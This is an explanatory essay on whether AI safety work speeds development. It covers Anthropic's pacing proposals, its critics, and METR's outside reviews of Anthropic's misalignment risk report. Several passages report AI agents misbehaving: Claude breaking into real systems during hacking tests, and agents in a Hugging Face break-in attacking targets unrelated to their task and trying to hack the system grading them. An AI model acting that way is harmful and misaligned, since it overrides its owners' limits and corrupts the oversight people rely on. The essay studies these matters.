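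Zarkesh also thinks the need to lead discouraged cooperation. Anthropic justifies staying ahead partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of Altman and OpenAI. If they trusted their competitors more, they would find it harder to defend their own acceleration. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) says that, as a result, Anthropic's example may have little effect on companies with which it has no trust or cooperation.

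The letter is valuable because its writer saw how the company made decisions and still gives it a great deal of credit, including for its evaluators and the January postponement. But it includes no estimate of how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic. Holding Claude back in 2022 didn't prevent the race, which suggests that Anthropic's absence may not have slowed it much, at least at first. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders and had far more influence on its rivals' actions, so Zarkesh's charge is more convincing for recent years than for the early ones.

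Trust seems necessary for some safety practices to spread, but not for others. Altman didn't need to trust Amodei to copy the evaluator pledge, and a company that wants to hire researchers can copy a safeguard from a rival it dislikes. Pacing does require trust, because a developer that slows down has to believe that the others are slowing down too. Zarkesh expects any agreement to slow down to involve judgement calls, even if outside evaluators check it.

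OpenAI has since published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which revealed how quickly its underlying models were improving. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh also acknowledges in the letter that OpenAI may prefer a pacing agreement based on perplexity because the terms would suit it, and warns that perplexity is only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do.

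## The charges that the claim is self-serving and cannot be tested

Zarkesh suspects that OpenAI may favour a form of pacing that suits OpenAI, and many people outside the industry are just as suspicious of every frontier developer. A company that profits from AI has an obvious reason to say its safety work will help AI arrive sooner. Critics also say that companies exaggerate this work, and that nobody could prove them wrong about its effects. The charges about motives mostly concern the strong version of the claim, where "faster" means one developer gaining on its rivals. The charge that the claim cannot be tested also applies when "faster" refers to the whole industry.

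### Who gains from the claim

In September 2026, days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to commercial ambition, citing as evidence that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's share sale.

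The claim can be self-serving even if the people who make it are sincere. Someone who fears AI and also runs an AI company will find it easy to believe that the careful course is the profitable one. The idea that safety work speeds up development is especially convenient, because anyone who believes it never has to choose between safety and speed.

Nate Soares, who posts online as So8res, is a long-standing critic of the race to build superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he wrote that AI executives admit their work could destroy humanity, then excuse themselves by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether that excuse is ever good enough, but he argues that anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force them to race.

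The charge of regulatory capture is more specific. In *保安全还是保速度？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that high safety standards may favour companies that already have enormous computing power and compliance staff, while raising costs for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing when he was President Trump's AI adviser.

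Lawmakers can avoid some of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The critics also have their own interests. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to developers if one happened.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. It would have overridden parts of state law and made it hard for the government to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted only a narrow override in exchange for a stronger national standard. He said the power to halt a model is so great that courts should guard against its abuse. He also promised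 changes to the section on state law.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft put Anthropic's business first. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. Max Tegmark similarly complains that AI companies stalled broad regulation for years.

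Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much law and Mowshowitz thinks it wants too little, but both complaints are consistent with Anthropic wanting predictable rules it can already meet. Such rules could help it gain on its rivals even if its safety work prevented no accidents.

### The reply that AI safety is not a corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers a cruder form of the charge, that companies invent the danger to raise their share price, distract people from present harms or get their competitors banned. He calls all of these claims clearly false.

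His first argument is that experts with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or higher. Some people have also risked money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

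Alexander also shows that the executives had these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between developers and hired an adviser, who proposed a coalition of labs to prevent one. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would win.

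Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Anthropic's warnings have made it enemies. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that shortly before Anthropic's share sale, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI.

This refutes the idea that the fear is fake. It is a much weaker reply to Karpf, who already accepts that Amodei is sincere, because a person can hold a belief honestly in 2013 and interpret it in a self-serving way in 2026. Alexander's witnesses also don't support the claim that safety work lets developers move faster. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, agreed with the company about the danger but still thought it was "gambling with our lives".

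A self-interested claim can still be true. If a company would say that safety work saves time whether or not it does, its saying so is not evidence, and people have to look at what happened. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had strong financial reasons to say that inspecting one another would keep their plants running, and unexpected shutdowns did become rarer. Motive matters most when the company's word is the only evidence, as with Amodei's account of how recruits spread safety practices. Amodei's remark that safety work makes business harder for Anthropic deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest.

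### Telling safety work from safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake. Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. In 2024, Ren and colleagues narrowed the term to mean misrepresenting capability progress as safety progress, which researchers can measure.

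The claim that safety work speeds up development makes safety-washing more tempting, because the fastest developer may be one that looks careful but does very little safety work. That works until an accident happens or an outsider looks closely.

One way to tell safety work from safety-washing is to ask whether the improvement would have happened anyway, since on some benchmarks any more capable model scores higher. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even alignment test scores are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to game the tests.

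Another way is to check whether a safeguard applies everywhere the public would expect it to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not filter contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. People who had read about the classifiers would hardly have guessed that they left out these conversations.

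Another test is whether the company publishes bad news from its safety work. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap, in a report that also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company interested only in appearances would probably not have volunteered either.

Outside scrutiny can improve safety work even before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

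These checks work better on particular pieces of work than on whole companies. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, are real safety work with a large gap, and neither "sincere" nor "safety-washing" describes them very well.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The leaked bill led to an unusually direct argument about Anthropic's sincerity. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic's response to the criticism still didn't address the central issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied at length two days later.

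Four of Calvin's items were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed computing deals worth $500 billion, let Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, and used a massive amount of computing power to accelerate its own research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before he called for pacing.

Two items were about the company's rules. Version 3 of the RSP had dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that set no binding rules for models used internally. Amodei defended both changes by saying the company needed flexibility.

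The last three were about what Anthropic told other people. It had written to Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. After the White House accord, it had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also circulated the draft bill, which Calvin acknowledged also contained good provisions. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled all three better and took responsibility for them.

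Calvin also said that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have denounced it for greed, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had helped safety and hurt Anthropic commercially. The table sets them beside guesses at the rewards that a company with no interest in safety might have expected.

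| Amodei's example | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible reward for an insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | Rules it can already meet |
| Strict biological safeguards | Customers who find them annoying | Protection from lawsuits and scandal |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Part of its market lead | Publicity about how powerful they are |
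| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political hostility | Influence over new laws |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and other deals | Popularity with consumers |
| Supporting export controls | Goodwill among chip sellers | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Sales | Less risk that rivals copy its models |
| Long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time and embarrassment | A reputation for openness |
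| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill around the share sale |

Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were expensive and didn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

### What a sacrifice proves

Amodei was appealing to what economists call a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worthwhile. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

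Suppose a decision costs a company c and brings in r through reputation, new customers and anything else it can sell. A sincere company also puts a value v on the safety itself. The insincere company makes the decision only if r is greater than c, while the sincere one makes it if r + v is greater than c. The decision therefore tells them apart only when

r < c < r + v

If the reward exceeds the cost, both companies make the decision and an observer learns nothing about either. A decision the company was forced to make is no better as evidence, which is why Mowshowitz's doubt matters.

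The stock gift and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies look like fairly good signals, since they have clear costs and only vague rewards. Support for export controls is a poor signal, because any American developer might want its Chinese rivals to have fewer chips. The Mythos delay is a better one. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic thought a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had such a model about eight months earlier, and had gone four of those months without a general release.

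Small sacrifices prove little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticized Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total at most 84 days.

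Calvin's list contains costly signals too. Anthropic has promised at least $1 billion for outside evaluation, and its computing deals were worth 500 times that. The comparison is crude, since the same computers serve customers and run safety experiments, but deals of that size still show that Anthropic strongly wants to stay ahead.

The logic also creates a problem for the strong version of the claim. If safety work made the company that does it faster and richer, r would be greater than c, and Anthropic's record would not be evidence of its sincerity, because a greedy company would have done the same. Dario Amodei's list is good evidence of sincerity only if the decisions on it left Anthropic worse off than its rivals. Most of them reduced revenue, not research time, but by the strong version's own reasoning, revenue pays for computing power, which leads to progress. So when Daniela Amodei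 says the market will reward safety and her brother lists what Anthropic has given up for it, they can't both be describing the same decisions.

They could be describing different safety measures. Work on reliability and privacy may save more time than it takes, while biological filters and delayed releases may not. Some measures might also save time only after many years, too late to attract an impatient company. The middle version of the claim could still be true as well, because a measure can save the industry time while putting the company that adopts it behind its competitors.

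Amodei's broader answer to Calvin was that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, since a company at the frontier has more influence over the others. That is consistent, but it makes Anthropic's conduct hard to use as evidence. If holding a model back and spending $500 billion to stay ahead both show that the company cares about safety, it isn't clear what conduct would show the opposite.

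### Whether anything could refute the claim

The claim about speed has the same weakness. Its supporters can credit safety work when nothing goes wrong, and say there wasn't enough of it when something does. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI added monitoring, and few people in the industry seem to have concluded that its earlier safety work was wasted.

The dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2 shows how this happens. In 2019, while Amodei worked there, OpenAI held back the largest version for fear of misuse. The AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked the decision then, and 吕 reports that LeCun brought it up again in September 2026, saying that people should laugh at the new warnings too. The delay alone could not have settled the argument, because a few months without harm could mean either that the model was harmless or that holding it back had worked. But no disaster followed the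 full release in November 2019, which suggests that the danger had been small.

Amodei's own warning is harder to check. According to 吕, he wrote in September that in an extreme case autonomous AI systems might take over the internet within six to twelve months. The warning has a deadline, September 2027, but no probability. If no takeover has happened by then, supporters of pacing can say that pacing prevented it.

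Cotra makes a similar complaint about companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks these claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, so outsiders should spend less effort auditing them and more producing evidence. The claim about speed is even vaguer because the people who make it rarely say which version they mean, although each version does imply a prediction.

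The weak version of the claim is that safety work slows a developer less than its safety budget suggests. This would be false if the work slowed the developer at least as much as the budget suggests once all losses were counted, including delayed releases and wrongly blocked customers. Companies could check this with records they already have.

The middle version predicts that developers as a group lose less time when they do more safety work, counting both the time spent on that work and the time lost to stoppages. It would be wrong if the additional safety work took more time than it saved by making stoppages rarer or shorter.

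If the strong version of the claim is true, the most careful developer should gain on rivals with similar money and computing power. It would be strong evidence against the claim if a less careful rival took the lead and kept it through several generations of models.

Comparing developers in this way is difficult because there are few of them and accidents are rare. In the worked example, a careless developer has an accident every two running years on average, and a careful one every 7.6. After three running years each, there is about a one-in-three chance that the careless developer has had the same number of accidents as the careful one, or fewer. Richer companies can also afford more safety work and more research, which could make safety look like the cause of their speed.

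Smaller incidents are more common, so researchers would have more to count. But a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more of them than one that doesn't search, so raw totals would make careful companies look worse. Lost research days are harder to hide, so they may be a better measure. If every developer recorded which projects stopped, why, and when they stopped and resumed, a few years of records might show whether developers with better safeguards restart sooner. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's pause of "several weeks" in the summer of 2026 are a start, but neither figure measures how much research was lost.

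Researchers could test the argument about trust by asking companies to choose between hypothetical contracts that differ only in price and in protection against catastrophic misuse. The choices would show whether buyers would pay anything like the 15.5 per cent extra that the careful developer in the worked example needs. Real sales are harder to interpret. Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter classifier after being unavailable for nineteen days, so either the classifier or the absence could have caused any fall in sales.

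Forecasts would help most if companies wrote them down before acting. When Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks, it could have published its estimates of the chance of a year-long stoppage with and without the delay. Others could then have seen whether the difference reached the 12 percentage points needed to break even. One outcome would prove very little, and nobody can score the forecast for the option the company rejected. But twenty such forecasts from several companies would show whether they could predict stoppages accurately, and a company that had to give a figure might be slower to claim that a delay would save time overall.

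### What METR could and could not check

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much outsiders can check with evidence like this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The review was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

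Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. A reviewer can examine each step and ask whether the conclusion follows, but it is much harder to check the underlying facts from a document the company wrote. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

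Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

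If AI models so far have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is poor evidence that safety work prevents catastrophes. A company that had done much less safety work might also have avoided one.

METR has since gained more access. Since 15 October, six of its staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

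METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was part of METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what Anthropic said about this speedup in public and in private. The public report put it at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

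Those statements differ only slightly, but outsiders could not have noticed the difference without access. METR had access and still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

Some critics don't think METR is independent enough for its findings to be conclusive. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Karpf expects low-paid evaluators with desks at Anthropic to end up applying for jobs there. He adds that supervisors inside banks have legal authority, whereas METR has only Anthropic's permission. The October review was too blunt to be the work of a captured evaluator, but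 METR still has no power to stop a training run.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. For the claim about speed, that would mean publishing each developer's safety spending, the days it lost and how quickly its models improved. A leading company will usually want to keep its rate of improvement from rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. A proper test of the strong version therefore probably depends on a regulator that can demand the figures from every developer at once.

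## Whether faster progress is a good result

Suppose a regulator did collect those figures and found that safety work brings more capable models sooner. Many people would be delighted. President Trump wants to stay ahead of China, companies want better tools, and people with untreatable diseases may not be able to wait long for a treatment. But some of those most worried about AI would be dismayed, because they think the industry already moves too fast. In this dispute, "faster" nearly always refers to the industry as a whole.

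### The objection that safety work removes obstacles

Accidents, public fear and the threat of new laws all hold AI developers back. Critics who want slower development often accept that safety work reduces these obstacles, and this worries them. Reassuring test results may calm voters who would otherwise demand strict rules. A quick fix for an alarming fault may satisfy lawmakers even if the fault was a symptom of a worse problem. And if developers respond to better protection by taking more risks, as the models of risk compensation predict, the public may not end up much safer.

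The one-developer formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose a model capable of causing a catastrophe is five years of full-speed progress away. With the inputs from the worked example, a developer that does no safety work reaches it in 7.5 years and has about 2.5 accidents on the way. A developer that devotes 13.4 per cent of its effort to safety reaches it in 6.5 years and has about 0.8. The safety work therefore gives outside researchers one year less to study the problem, and prevents one or two accidents that might have frightened lawmakers into acting.

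However, the careful developer reaches the dangerous model having done about nine months' worth of full-time safety work, while the careless one has done none. Whether that makes up for the lost year depends on the kind of work. Learning why models deceive people would help with the dangerous model, but stopping leaks of customer data would bring that model closer while doing almost nothing to make it safer.

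The part about accidents is uncomfortable, since accidents hurt people and lawmakers may not learn from them. But critics can ask for a law that slows the industry down before an accident happens, so they don't have to hope for one.

### What happened at OpenAI

Some critics cite the early careers of Anthropic's founders to support this objection. These critics regard the founders as moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI considerably while believing they were making it safer.

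In 2017 Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, which was the beginning of RLHF. In one of their first experiments, they taught a simulated figure to do backflips. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei then wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it. OpenAI's first GPT model was too limited, so safety researchers helped train larger ones, which led to GPT-2.

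Hao reports that Amodei next argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately, so that OpenAI would have time to make them safe while it was ahead. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Google, Meta and several Chinese companies then learned from GPT-3 what large language models could do.

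Hao doubts the usual defence that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the underlying design, but its leaders didn't fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese investors also waited for proof that the models could make money. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Safety researchers can't take all the credit or blame for any speed-up, because Alec Radford built the first GPT and Ilya Sutskever directed the scaling.

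RLHF is the best example of safety research improving a product, so supporters of the weak version of the claim cite it with good reason, but critics cite it too. Both sides agree that RLHF made language models more useful and helped set off a commercial race. They disagree about whether this was a good result.

### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, posting as So8res, doubts that AI executives act as though they believe their own warnings. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

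Soares argues that executives have a duty to change the circumstances that force them to race. If he is right, a safety measure that makes the race run more smoothly isn't much of an achievement, and it could do harm if it makes the race easier to tolerate. Soares published this argument two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown, so the call evidently hadn't satisfied him.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use up its lead on alignment research, and then let AI improve itself the rest of the way. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead may be less than a month. In that case, racing would have sped up the industry and left hardly any time for the research that was supposed to justify it. In a letter to former colleagues at Anthropic,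 Zarkesh wrote that the same belief in staying ahead makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

### Replies to the critics

People who welcome faster progress usually cite medicine first. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he has personal reasons to want this soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

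About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. No real AI model would prevent every death in its first year, so the true threshold is probably lower. This rough estimate leaves out the interests of future generations, which favour caution, and the possibility that a dictatorship uses the year to get ahead, which favours speed.

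Two people can care equally about curing cancer and still disagree about delay, because they estimate the risk of extinction differently. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, and that a year of research would cut it to 8 per cent, should want the delay, while someone who puts the risk at zero should oppose any delay.

People could also keep benefiting from existing AI during a slowdown at the frontier. Amodei told an audience in September that people now get only 5 to 10 per cent of AI's potential value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. If that is right, hospitals and companies have years of useful work to do with current models, though some cures may need stronger ones.

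The second reply is that careful developers need to stay near the front to have any influence. CA23 criticizes Anthropic but concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, isn't persuaded that this justifies racing. Anthropic's example leads others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices, which Mowshowitz thinks are still woefully inadequate. Amodei also admits that a company in second place can set an example, though a less powerful one, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had to lead.

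Another danger is bad law. Anthropic warned in 2024 that governments might regulate in a panic, and by September 2026 Washington was close to panic. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session so they could do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

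Critics might prefer a clumsy law to no law, but a rushed intervention may not even slow the research they fear. When the government suddenly restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers lost access to both models for up to nineteen days, while Anthropic could still train new ones. This reply is persuasive only if laws made in calmer periods are better, and Congress passed no general law on frontier AI safety in the calmer years before 2026.

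### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Until 2026 Amodei held that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it should invest heavily in safety while doing so. On 12 September he wrote that this was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He therefore saw faster progress, which the claim presents as a benefit of safety work, as one of the dangers.

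The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the AI agents' behavior alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

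This is a reasonable account of what alignment researchers can learn, but people might also use extra time in other ways. Amodei says that society needs more time to decide how to use AI. That was also true in 2023, and legislators can set up an inspectorate before a dangerous model exists. His explanation also resembles the reasoning that critics attack in the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is that researchers need powerful models before they can make powerful models safe.

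### Three steps and five principles

Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do, so that others can verify any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China, and deal with the difficulty of checking compliance.

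Each step could provide only a limited amount of time. Amodei says democracies would create a serious national security risk if they slowed down by more than their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months at most. The second step could therefore provide a year at most, the bottom of the range he hopes for. A second year would require China's cooperation or export controls that lengthen the lead.

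The November sequel turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI never fully takes over improving itself, and it would pace frontier development more generally. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would delay a developer for long only if a problem turned up, whereas the speed limits and pacing would slow it even if nobody had found one. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve its successors is one such limit.

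Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz calls this a theory of operational excellence, meaning that competent people can handle the problem by taking moderate care. He agrees that this is mostly true of current systems, but does not agree that it will be true of superintelligence.

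Mowshowitz strongly supports two other parts of the essay. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Someone who wanted a law mainly to speed up development would probably ask for a single national rule and some protection from lawsuits.

### What this does to the claim

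Amodei's new position is incompatible with the strong version of the claim as a guide to what a developer should do. If the safest developer were also the fastest, Anthropic could do more safety work and let its rivals fall behind. Instead, he wants governments to make the other companies slow down too, which would be unnecessary if slowing down gave Anthropic an advantage.

Amodei has also stopped using anything like the middle version as his main argument. A year of pacing could still prevent a disaster followed by a five-year ban, in which case the industry would reach advanced AI sooner by slowing down. But he wants the year because it would make AI safer, and he would presumably still want it if no ban were coming.

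Two parts of the older argument survive. Amodei promises that progress "will still seem fast", which is close to the weak version's claim that caution slows progress less than people expect. He also says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. That is plausible because companies that all slow down by the same amount keep their rank, though they all release their next models later.

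Berkowitz offers a more cynical form of the middle version, suggesting that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If Sanders's ban was a real possibility, a modest slowdown could have been the fastest option available. The ban's chances are hard to judge, but Congress had failed to pass a testing law and was not close to outlawing advanced AI.

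### How others reacted

Calls to slow AI development preceded Amodei's. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and that Sam Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

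Even so, the response on 12 September was unusual for an industry whose leaders rarely agree. Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon. By evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These endorsements were not commitments, and none of the three named an amount by which his own company would slow down.

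Altman did announce one sacrifice for safety. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is hard to square with Daniela Amodei's belief that the market will reward safety, since Altman seems to have expected public shareholders to get in the way of that work.

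David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was another attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic took a small step in that direction eleven weeks later, when it postponed its next big training run.

President Trump was dismissive, telling reporters the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". But he acknowledged that the country could put up guardrails. His administration has since taken some of the steps Amodei wanted, including an accord that encourages outside evaluation and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

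The most direct disagreement came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He told CBS News that he wants America to develop AI "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), though he added that speed shouldn't mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). On 15 September, he and Amodei spoke one after the other at a conference in San Francisco. 정 reports that Huang called safety the top priority but an engineering problem, and denied that developers have to trade it against speed. He thought that good test environments would manage the risks, that companies could hold back anything they hadn't shown to be safe, and that no new laws were necessary.

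Huang is now closer to the original claim than Amodei is. But his remedy wouldn't have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test environment with unreleased OpenAI models. In August he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang has suggested the labs' alarm about hacking also serves as a sales pitch.

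### Anthropic's own pace

Less than two months after Amodei's first essay, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

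The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

The finding doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since most of the year METR studied came before his essay, and the acceleration was one of his reasons for writing it. But METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data that would slow Anthropic down on its own, so somebody would have to decide to slow it down.

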